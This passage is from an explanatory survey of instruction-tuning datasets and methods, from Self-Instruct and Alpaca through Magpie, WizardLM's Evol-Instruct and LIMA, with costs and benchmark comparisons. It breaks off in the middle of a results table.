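Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, and the outputs averaged 19 words. Generating the data cost about $600 in fees to OpenAI, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost another $338.

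### Why faulty data still helped

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each. *Self-Instruct* reports that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. In 54% of the examples, all three parts were valid. In one failed example, GPT-3 generated a task to find the best-paid of several job candidates, but the input described six people only by rows of consecutive numbers, and the output was "Highest salary".

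Training on this material nevertheless raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The untuned GPT-3 scored low partly because it did not stop generating text, so a fairer comparison is GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data, which scored 37.9.

The researchers also wrote 252 new instructions closer to everyday use, on subjects such as email, social media and programming. Two of the people who wrote them rated the models' answers on a four-level scale, without knowing which model had produced which answer. They agreed substantially on which answers were acceptable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Untuned GPT-3 mostly failed again. GPT-3 trained on its own data did far better than GPT-3 trained on either of the academic collections.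 If answers with minor flaws are counted as acceptable, it was only 5% behind text-davinci-001, though OpenAI's two later versions remained well ahead.

The researchers attribute the data's success to the fact that most faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. One answer in the dataset gives the wrong procedure for buying a car with bitcoin, but it is relevant and orderly, and it stops when it is finished. The loss L rewards the student for matching all of this, including the errors. But the errors differ from one example to the next, while nearly all the examples share the pattern of reading a request, answering it and stopping, so the student probably learns that pattern best.

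The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions, far too few to have taught GPT-3 the content of 119 unfamiliar tasks. On the everyday instructions, performance improved up to about 16,000 training instructions and then almost stopped improving.

The errors did make the trained model worse. The researchers kept the instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, and trained GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better in the human ratings. That gain doesn't measure the effect of the errors alone, since text-davinci-003 may also have written clearer or fuller answers where GPT-3's were already correct.

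### Alpaca

In that last experiment, GPT-3 learned from a better model. Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built a whole dataset that way for *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003 write the instructions, inputs and outputs. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples.

A stronger teacher allowed a simpler process. According to the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the group made four changes besides replacing the model:

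- A new prompt stated the requirements for a good instruction, which an instruct model can follow.
- The teacher wrote 20 instructions at a time, which cut the cost considerably.
- Classification tasks no longer had a separate procedure.
- Each instruction had only one instance.

The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

Taori and colleagues tested Alpaca on the everyday instructions from *Self-Instruct*. In a blind comparison, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of its teacher model, text-davinci-003, 89 times. With 179 comparisons, this result is consistent with a true win rate for Alpaca anywhere between about 43% and 58%. The test also covered only single requests, not longer conversations. Taori and colleagues called it preliminary and acknowledged its limited scale and diversity.

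Alpaca's developers also published some of its mistakes. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. It also seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's answers were short.

The group put a demonstration online with an OpenAI content filter and watermarked output. It shut the demonstration down on 21 March 2023, eight days after announcing the model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The group had said from the start that Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. It also ruled out commercial use, because LLaMA's licence forbade it and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models'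 output to develop competitors.

Self-Instruct and Alpaca support different conclusions, although Alpaca is often described as an application of Self-Instruct. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generates the training data and is then fine-tuned on it. Only the seed tasks and the filters come from outside GPT-3, so most of the improvement must come from making its existing abilities easier to use. Alpaca instead fine-tunes LLaMA on answers from text-davinci-003, which had already learned from OpenAI's human demonstrations and preference judgements. Those answers indirectly pass on some of that human work. Alpaca's results alone therefore can't show how much ability LLaMA already had and how much it gained from text-davinci-003. Later studies of imitation tested this question directly.

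Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project mentioned in *Self-Instruct*, made this change before Alpaca did, using text-davinci-002 to write its data. But Alpaca was cheap and easy to copy, and others built on it within weeks. Databricks (2023) tuned a years-old open model in the same way, and it also began to follow instructions, which suggested that the method did not depend on anything special about LLaMA.

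A few researchers kept to the original idea of having a base model write its own instructions. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) did this and tried to make the instructions more varied. It first had the model list topics, then removed duplicates and asked the model for instructions of a given type on each topic.

### Requests and answers from people

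Other developers doubted that a model could invent the requests that people actually make. The Vicuna project, whose members came from several universities, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people published their exchanges with ChatGPT. Real users had written the requests, but a proprietary model had still written the answers. The dataset has only about a third more entries than Alpaca's, but conversations are much longer than Alpaca's single exchanges, and LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the dataset as 40 times larger. The developers raised the maximum length of a training example from 512 tokens to 2,048 and computed the loss on all the chatbot's replies. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

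Vicuna became known for reaching "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, a figure its developers got by having GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and then score the models' answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 preferred it to Alpaca on more than 90% of questions. The developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. They released the model's weights but said they had no plan to release the conversations.

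Databricks looked for data without OpenAI's text in it. Its first model, Dolly, had used Alpaca's data, and customers most often asked whether they could use it commercially. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi said "the answer was unfortunately 'no'" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Databricks then ran a contest asking its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, which Ghodsi described as "a reverse Jeopardy" (Tech Brew, 2023). They produced about 15,000 examples in categories taken from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming, summarisation and information extraction. Databricks published the examples under a licence that permits commercial use. It also used them to train Dolly 2.0, which was based on EleutherAI's Pythia and which Databricks said was not state of the art.

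*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) criticised synthetic instruction sets for lacking complexity and creativity. The OpenAssistant project relied on more than 13,500 volunteers instead, and collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form trees that each start with a prompt. Several people write competing replies to it, and each reply can lead to further prompts. Other volunteers rate the messages and rank the replies, so the dataset can be used for both instruction tuning and preference training.

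Volunteers preferred writing opening prompts to answering them, and they wrote so many that a lottery chose which ones would continue. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt and only 10,968 are complete. The human-written text is narrow in its own way, because English and Spanish dominate and a small number of very active people wrote a large share of it.

### Instruction backtranslation

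A web page that explains how to prune roses already contains a good answer, so it needs only a matching question to become a training example. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a model to write these questions. They trained one copy of LLaMA on 3,200 good examples from OpenAssistant to predict the instruction from the answer, the reverse of the usual direction. This copy then wrote instructions for 502,133 passages of web text.

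Another copy, trained on the same examples in the normal direction, scored each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a new model on the best pairs, used it to rescore every pair, and trained the final model on the new selection. The strictest threshold kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%. During training, a system message indicated whether an answer came from the web or from an OpenAssistant volunteer, so the model could learn from web text without always writing like it.

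Adding more pairs improved the model only when they had passed the selection step. The 65-billion-parameter version, named Humpback, won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge, even though no stronger model had written any of its training data.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasing amounts of data from several sources. For each source they fitted the formula

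w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate against text-davinci-003, N is the number of examples and α shows how fast w rises as data is added. Alpaca's data had an α of 1.99. A version of it with answers from GPT-4 reached 5.40, a large effect from changing the teacher. OpenAssistant's was 4.43, Vicuna's 4.53 and Humpback's 6.95, while FLAN's collection of academic tasks had only 0.22.

This comparison puts Alpaca at a disadvantage. Its teacher was text-davinci-003, so even a perfect copy of that model would win only half the time. The judge, GPT-4, may also have favoured text that GPT-4 wrote. Neither problem affects the results for OpenAssistant and Humpback, which show that data made without a stronger teacher model could match or beat the distilled data of the time.

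### Magpie

By 2024 the instruct versions of open-weight models were good enough to generate training data for other models. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) used them to write requests without seed tasks or a description of the requests wanted. The researchers gave Llama 3 Instruct only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, and the model continued it with a plausible request. They then sent each request back to the model as a user message and recorded its answer.

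Xu and colleagues produced 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one, at an estimated $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand, respectively. It is not obvious why the method works, since developers usually mask the prompt in instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues note that it works even with models tuned this way and suggest, without settling the question, that these models retain some memory of the instructions they saw.

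To compare the datasets, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on each one. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers to 805 prompts and the results are corrected for its preference for long answers. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics.

| Training data | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers | Conversations | Win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
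|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | not reported |
| ShareGPT | Users | OpenAI's models | 112,000 | 9.7 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | Users | OpenAI's models | 652,000 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
| Magpie, 8B teacher | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 52.2 |
| Magpie, 70B teacher | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 47.9 |
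| Meta's own post-training | not public | not public | over 10 million | 22.9 | 71.7 |

The most informative rows are the two in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote both the requests and the answers. Its Magpie data gave three times the win rate of its Self-Instruct data. The Magpie set is three times larger and has been filtered, but size alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since GenQA, another synthetic set, had 6.47 million conversations and reached only 9.1%. The source of the requests evidently matters, as well as the model that answers them.

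The comparison with real users' requests is less clear, because those datasets also differ in their answers, some of which came from older models. Mathematics was Magpie's weakness. More than half of the requests in the 70B set were for information, and few required reasoning. After Xu and colleagues added 150,000 examples on mathematics, code and reasoning, the GSM8K score rose to 63.1%, still well below Meta's 71.7%.

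Magpie's data depends indirectly on private data. Llama 3 Instruct could write such requests and answers only because Meta had trained it on more than 10 million unpublished examples. Magpie gives other developers some of the benefit of those examples without access to them.

### Where generation breaks down

A model asked repeatedly for new tasks starts to repeat itself. Xu and colleagues observe that synthetic data tends to become less diverse as a dataset grows, partly because new instructions stay too close to the seeds. Using an instruct model to write the tasks may make this worse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found that those from instruct models varied much less in content than those from base models. Larger instruct models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. Asking the model to brainstorm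 first, or to write several different stories together, did not restore the variety.

If the same holds for writing tasks, moving from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 increased accuracy but reduced variety. Alpaca's developers, however, reported that their data was much more diverse than the original Self-Instruct data. Their evidence was a chart of the main verbs and objects in the instructions, which shows differences in wording better than differences in the work required.

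*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), a study of models that write teaching material, shows the same distinction. Fine-tuning open-weight models reduced the overlap in wording between their outputs by 12.6% on average, and their similarity in an embedding space, a numerical measure of meaning, by 20.6%. Yet 96% of the acceptable mathematics problems still required the student to compute or construct something. The other seven types of task shared the remaining 4%, so a dataset can look more varied on the usual measures and still include few examples of most kinds of problem.

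The generating model's gaps and errors also pass into the data. *Self-Instruct* warned that its gains might be concentrated in tasks common in pretraining text, with little improvement on unusual or creative ones, and that repeated generation could amplify social stereotypes. GPT-3 also had trouble producing balanced labels, and generating the label first was meant to reduce this bias. A similarity filter doesn't detect wrong answers, so researchers soon began selecting subsets of Alpaca's data.

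### Synthetic prompts in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods put more work into each prompt and check it more thoroughly. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about two seed prompts and plans a new one before writing it. For mathematics and science, the model also solves the problem it wrote and records the answer. It then makes several fresh attempts, given only the problem. If the most common answer differs from the recorded one, the researchers discard the problem as either wrong or too hard. This catches many of the errors that Self-Instruct let through, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

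Open-ended prompts have no answer to check, so the model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The lowest score becomes the prompt's score. The researchers keep the highest-scoring prompt from every 32 generated from the same pair of seeds. They draw both seeds from the same category because mixing categories, such as storytelling and programming, can produce unnatural requests.

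Yu and colleagues use the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the open-ended prompts for DPO, rather than for instruction tuning. In their experiments, the new prompts gave better results than ordinary Self-Instruct prompts. They also gave better results than human-written prompts from WildChat on two tests of instruction following, and better results than existing sets of reasoning problems on mathematics and science benchmarks.

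*FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into training pairs by combining real requests with human-written answers. It starts with about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums. A small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with blanks, so a question about repotting an orchid could become a question about repotting any plant. A retrieval system finds templates that suit a document, and another small model fills in the blanks and picks out the answer, at least 80% of which must come word for word from the document. This method produced more than a billion pairs. It extends backtranslation by taking the form of each question from a real user.

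Some researchers now look for gaps in a dataset before they train on it. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on several synthetic sets of school mathematics problems and found that its measure of each set's diversity correlated with the fine-tuned model's performance. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure diversity by a model's internal activity instead of by the text. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity down into interpretable features, to find features that a seed dataset fails to activate. They then generate examples that activate those features. A model trained on only 2,000 of these examples had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 comparable to that of a model trained on Magpie data.

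Developers also use synthetic text to vary the wording of existing tasks. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a description of Nvidia's data-generation software, reports that rewording the same question changed early Nemotron models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Nvidia started with 50 hand-written combinations of introduction and answer format, had a model vary their tone, strictness, length and order, and used model judges to remove faulty versions. When training Nemotron 3 Nano, it used the varied instructions in 75% of the examples and the standard wording in the rest, which roughly halved the model's sensitivity to phrasing on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

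## WizardLM: rewriting instructions to make them harder

The instruction datasets of early 2023 contained few hard requests, whether written by people or models. *WizardLM* (2023), by researchers mostly at Microsoft, attributes this to human annotators, because few are experts, difficult tasks take effort to invent, and people tire. When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of instructions, it rated even the real users' requests in ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's data, as mostly easy or moderate. Their method, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite existing instructions several times, making them a little harder each time.

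### How Evol-Instruct works

The process starts with a pool of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each round, the software takes every instruction and picks one of six rewriting prompts at random, with equal probability. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder, which the researchers call in-depth evolving:

- Add a constraint or requirement.
- Deepen the question or widen its scope.
- Replace general concepts with specific ones.
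- Require several steps of reasoning where a few simple ones would have been enough.
- Complicate the input by adding material such as code, a table or a database.

The sixth, in-breadth evolving, asks for a completely new instruction in the same domain, with similar length and difficulty but on a rarer subject.

ChatGPT rewrites the instructions. Under the in-depth prompts, it must make each instruction "a bit harder" for ChatGPT and GPT-4 while ensuring that people can still understand and answer it. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because the researchers thought that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse.

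ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and the software discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that the old and new instructions have the same requirements, depth and breadth.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT could not cope with the request.
- The answer contains only punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The rewrite includes phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

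An instruction whose rewrite fails goes back into the pool unchanged and is tried again in the next round. The table shows how an invented instruction might change over four rounds.

| Round | Operation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | How do I work out how much paint to buy for a room? |
| 1 | Add a constraint | How do I work out how much paint to buy for a room if the walls need two coats? |
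| 2 | Make concrete | How many litres of paint do I need for two coats on the walls of a bedroom 4 metres long, 3 metres wide and 2.5 metres high? |
| 3 | Require more reasoning | The same, leaving out a door of 2 square metres, and which tins should I buy to spend the least? |
| 4 | Complicate the input | The same, with a table of tin sizes, prices and the area that a litre covers |

A first-round rewrite such as "What quantity of paint should I purchase for a room?" should be discarded, because it changes only the wording. As the questions get harder, the answers get longer because they involve more steps. In the final version, the walls measure 35 square metres, or 33 without the door, so two coats cover 66 square metres. If a litre covers 11 square metres, the room needs 6 litres, and the answer must still compare the prices of different combinations of tins.

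The four rules do not test whether a rewrite makes sense or whether its answer is correct. In the paper's illustration, one question derived from "1+1=?" is how to prove that 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture". The conjecture is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes, so the question makes little sense, but it could pass all four rules.

Four rounds of rewriting took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions. If all four rewrites of an instruction succeed, the chance that none of them is in-breadth is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. In-breadth rewriting therefore replaces about half of the original tasks with different ones at some point, which makes the dataset more varied as well as harder.

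### Comparisons with Vicuna and ChatGPT

The researchers drew 70,000 instructions at random from all the rounds, to match the size of Vicuna's dataset, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. They built a test set of 218 instructions covering 29 skills, with a more even spread of difficulty than Vicuna's 80 questions. Ten annotators ranked answers from WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written which. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the new test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's questions.

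ChatGPT beat WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, and the rest were ties. But on prompts with a difficulty of 8 or more, WizardLM won by 42.9% to 35.0%, a result the paper's abstract highlights. This is surprising because ChatGPT wrote WizardLM's training answers, but the group of prompts was small. If a third of the test set was that hard, WizardLM's lead was about six prompts.

Unlike the human annotators, GPT-4 as a judge favored ChatGPT on the hard prompts, giving WizardLM about 88% of ChatGPT's score. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to the annotators preferring tidy formatting and partly to their giving extra credit for code that ran. The human result is therefore weak evidence that WizardLM was better than ChatGPT at solving hard problems.

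The claim that WizardLM reached 78% of ChatGPT's performance is also based on GPT-4's scores, following Vicuna's evaluation procedure. The figure is WizardLM's average score divided by ChatGPT's, not the share of ChatGPT's tasks that WizardLM could do. A fluent answer with a serious mistake may still get most of the marks. WizardLM scored above 90% of ChatGPT's level on 17 of the 29 skills but was clearly behind in code, mathematics and reasoning.

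### Code and mathematics

In programming, tests can show whether a model's answer works, so a judge's taste matters less. In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted Evol-Instruct to Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming instructions. Two of their five operations have no counterpart in the original method. One supplies faulty code to mislead the solver, and the other requires the solution to meet stricter time or memory limits. After each round they fine-tuned a model on all the data so far and tested it on separate problems, planning to stop when the score fell. Three rounds worked best and produced about 78,000 examples.

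HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. Training on the rewritten instructions raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, from 33.6% to 57.3%. It raised the score of the 34-billion-parameter Python version of Meta's CodeLlama from 53.7% to 71.5%. Meta's own instruct version of CodeLlama scored 41.5%.

Luo and colleagues also trained a separate model on each round's data, using about 19,000 or 20,000 examples per model. The model trained on the original instructions scored 45.7%, the first-round model 56.1%, and the fourth-round model only 51.2%. When they equalized the amount of text instead of the number of examples, the first-round model still scored higher than the original, 51.8% to 44.5%. Extra data does not explain the gain, and difficulty alone does not either, since rewriting the same instructions further did not help.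 Some of the initial gain may also come from better answers, if the original instructions kept the answers an older OpenAI model had written for Code Alpaca.

*WizardMath* (2023) rewrites the training problems of GSM8K and MATH in two rounds that make them easier and three that make them harder. GPT-4 wrote the new problems and their step-by-step solutions. Removing duplicates and problems too similar to the test questions left 418,000 examples.

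They then added reinforcement learning with two reward models, both trained on GPT-4's judgements. One scores a problem for difficulty and clarity, and the other scores each step of a solution. The total reward is

r = r_q × min(s₁, …, s_L)

where r_q is the problem's score and s₁ to s_L are the scores of the L steps, so a single bad step lowers the reward for the whole solution. In one example, a solution counts the animals on a farm and in a zoo but leaves out the zoo's 20 sheep. The first six steps score above 0.9, and the faulty addition scores 0.11. A reward model that judged only the complete solution gave it 0.89.

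For Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on the rewritten problems raised the GSM8K score from 42.9% to 82.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 90.7%. The same steps raised the MATH score from 12.9% to 48.1% and then to 55.4%. Fine-tuning accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement on each test, though its data was derived from the two benchmarks' training problems.

The rounds that made problems easier give the best evidence of how much difficulty contributes. Mistral 7B scored 59.7% on GSM8K and 15.1% on MATH when fine-tuned on only the original 7,500 problems. Adding one round of easier problems raised these scores to 71.9% and 30.3%, while adding one round of harder problems instead raised them to 73.7% and 33.4%. Either kind of rewriting produced most of the gain, probably because both supplied more problems and replaced hand-written solutions with GPT-4's. Harder problems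 raised scores by about two points more than easier ones on GSM8K and three points more on MATH.

### Automated rewriting rules

People had to write new rewriting rules for each subject, since stricter memory limits make sense for code but not for conversation. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave this work to a model. Their general prompt asks the model to list ways of making an instruction harder, plan a combination of them, write the new version and review it. A second model studies the results of several rounds on a small sample, identifies faults and revises the prompt. It proposes several revisions at a time, and the software keeps the one with the lowest failure rate:

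λ = (number of failed rewrites) / (number of instructions tested)

The software detects failed rewrites by checking the answer. If the answer begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, for instance, the rewritten instruction probably left out something the model needed. This check again misses fluent answers to flawed questions. Zeng and colleagues examined 200 GSM8K problems rewritten with the initial prompt and found contradictions, irrelevant details and unrealistic calculations. Revising the prompt helped at first, but after 12 revisions the trained model's performance fell quickly.

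When GPT-4 did the rewriting, the automated rules raised Mistral 7B's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 70.7%, compared with 63.2% for WizardLM's hand-written rules. The hand-written rules brought no improvement on MT-Bench, a conversation test of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 ShareGPT examples, which contain real users' requests. Training on the original examples gave a score of 6.88, compared with 6.80 after rewriting with the hand-written rules and 7.51 with the automated ones.

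### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 the WizardLM team, at Microsoft Research Asia, released WizardLM-2. OctoAI's *Toxicity Test Results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft removed it within hours. In a post on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and was completing it. According to a report by The Information excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content.

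Microsoft withdrew the model because the team had skipped a test, and none of these accounts reports that it had failed one. The removal had little practical effect. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Difficulty, length or a better teacher

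A difference in teacher models can't explain WizardLM's lead over Alpaca. For the conference version of the paper, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) retrained Alpaca on 70,000 instructions, the same number as WizardLM, and replaced its original answers with ones from ChatGPT, which also wrote WizardLM's. WizardLM, now with 13 billion parameters, still did better, especially in code and mathematics.

A stronger teacher does increase the gain, but how much depends on the subject. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in the rewriting rounds for the 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder, the HumanEval score rose only from 73.2% to 73.8%, and an instruct version of CodeLlama in the same role still gave 70.1%. The choice mattered more in mathematics, where WizardMath's fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 82.8% on GSM8K with GPT-4's data and 76.7% with data from Llama 3 70B. However, *Smaller Language Models Are Better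 Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and concludes that the smaller model is the better rewriter.

Length is harder to separate from difficulty. In *Tree-Instruct*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn each of 1,000 Alpaca instructions into a tree of its concepts, add 3, 6 or 10 new ones, and turn the tree back into a sentence. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, including those to the unchanged instructions. LLaMA 2's win rate against text-davinci-003 was 46.0% after training on the original instructions, and rose to 59.5%, 66.4% and 72.7% with 3, 6 and 10 added concepts.

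The hardest set contained about three times as much text as the original 1,000 examples. Zhao, Yu and colleagues therefore also trained on 4,000 simple examples, which together had 24% more text than the hardest set, and got 55.9%. By that comparison, extra text accounts for about 10 of the 27 points gained. But the experiment controls only for the total amount of text. Each hard example was about three times as long as a simple one, so the student model may have learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to prefer as a judge.

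*Tree-Instruct* also found that WizardLM's rewrites often drift from the original task. After three rounds of deepening, an instruction about reducing air pollution called for methods based on "quantum and classical scientific principles", which made it sound harder but didn't make it a better problem.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from WizardLM's 70,000, regardless of difficulty. Llama 2 7B trained on these beat the same model trained on the full set, with GPT-4 as judge, and the method worked on Alpaca's data too. In a study with 425 human judgements, people told to disregard length preferred the long-answer Alpaca model to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Long answers therefore seem to teach something people value. They may also be a sign of difficulty, since harder questions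 usually need longer answers.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, compared several ways of choosing 6,000 examples from a larger pool. To measure complexity, they rewrote 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times with WizardLM's prompts, had ChatGPT rank the six versions of each, and trained a small model to predict the resulting scores. They made a similar scorer for answer quality. They used two pools, a stronger one with WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat data and a weaker one with Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN data. The table gives MT-Bench scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

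| Examples chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Most complex instructions | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Best answers | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Choosing the most complex instructions worked better than choosing the longest answers in the stronger pool, and about as well in the weaker one. The differences are small, though, and another comparison in the same paper reports a score of only 4.34 for random selection from the weaker pool, so gaps of about half a point there may be due to chance.

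Harder instructions thus have some effect beyond lengthening answers, most clearly in code and mathematics, where a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the gain. Even there, much of the benefit comes from one round of rewriting. Win rates in conversation are weaker evidence, because harder instructions nearly always lead to longer answers.

### Difficulty in reinforcement learning

By 2026 researchers were adjusting problem difficulty during reinforcement learning, where the right level depends on the model being trained. If a model solves a problem with probability p and each attempt earns 1 or 0, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. *D²Evo* (2026) therefore treats problems of medium difficulty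 as the most useful, and notes that challenging problems become easy during training while the hardest usually remain too hard for the model to solve.

*SEIF* (2026) keeps changing the difficulty of instructions during training. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models meet requirements that a program can check, such as length limits. The starting model scored 73.9, and the best compared method with fixed difficulty scored 76.6.

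Producing hard problems on demand remains difficult. *D²Evo* had a base model write new questions modelled on existing ones and found that fewer were usable when the existing questions were harder. The method therefore bases new questions on real data and trains the model that writes them alongside the model that solves them.

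## LIMA: fine-tuning on a thousand selected examples

In *LIMA* ("less is more for alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples by human writers, with no preference training. Alpaca and WizardLM, by contrast, were trained on tens of thousands of examples from OpenAI's models.

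### The thousand examples

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites where people answer questions or write for one another. Lengths in the table are averages, in tokens.

| Source | Examples | Request length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short fiction | 150 | 34 | 274 |
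| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The paper describes the last 250 examples as written by hand, but 50 of them came from the existing Super-NaturalInstructions dataset, and the researchers made only light edits to some of those. The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but, because they are long, about half of the answer text.

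Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each on its own subject. To stop the largest sites from dominating, the researchers sampled with a "temperature" of 3. Under the usual formula, this makes a site's chance of selection proportional to the cube root of its size, so a site a thousand times larger than another supplies only ten times as many examples. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers.

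For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, LIMA picked a category and then an article, and used the article's title as the request. LIMA chose the Reddit stories by hand because popular Reddit answers are often jokes.

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests but answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, and early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model. Thirteen of the requests were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote answers that fully or partly refused them and explained why.

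### Training

LIMA's dataset contains about 750,000 tokens, and LLaMA's pretraining used 1.4 trillion, so there was one token of instruction data for every 1.9 million tokens of pretraining. For FLAN the ratio was about one to 10,000. LIMA was trained on its data repeatedly, but even counting ten passes, the ratio is only about one to 190,000.

Training made 15 passes over the thousand examples in batches of 32, for a total of fewer than 500 updates. The learning rate fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The researchers cut texts off at 2,048 tokens and added a new token to mark the end of each turn, because LLaMA's end-of-text token might have acquired other meanings during pretraining.

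The researchers had trouble deciding when to stop training. The usual guide is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on examples outside the training set. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 such examples from Stack Exchange rose during training, which normally means that a model is overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of LIMA's answers rose as well. The researchers therefore read answers to 50 development prompts and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

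### Comparisons with other models

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the researchers. The two groups had been in close contact beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompts share some assumptions. For each prompt, crowd workers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and chose the better one or neither.

| Compared with | LIMA better (%) | Neither clearly better (%) | LIMA worse (%) |
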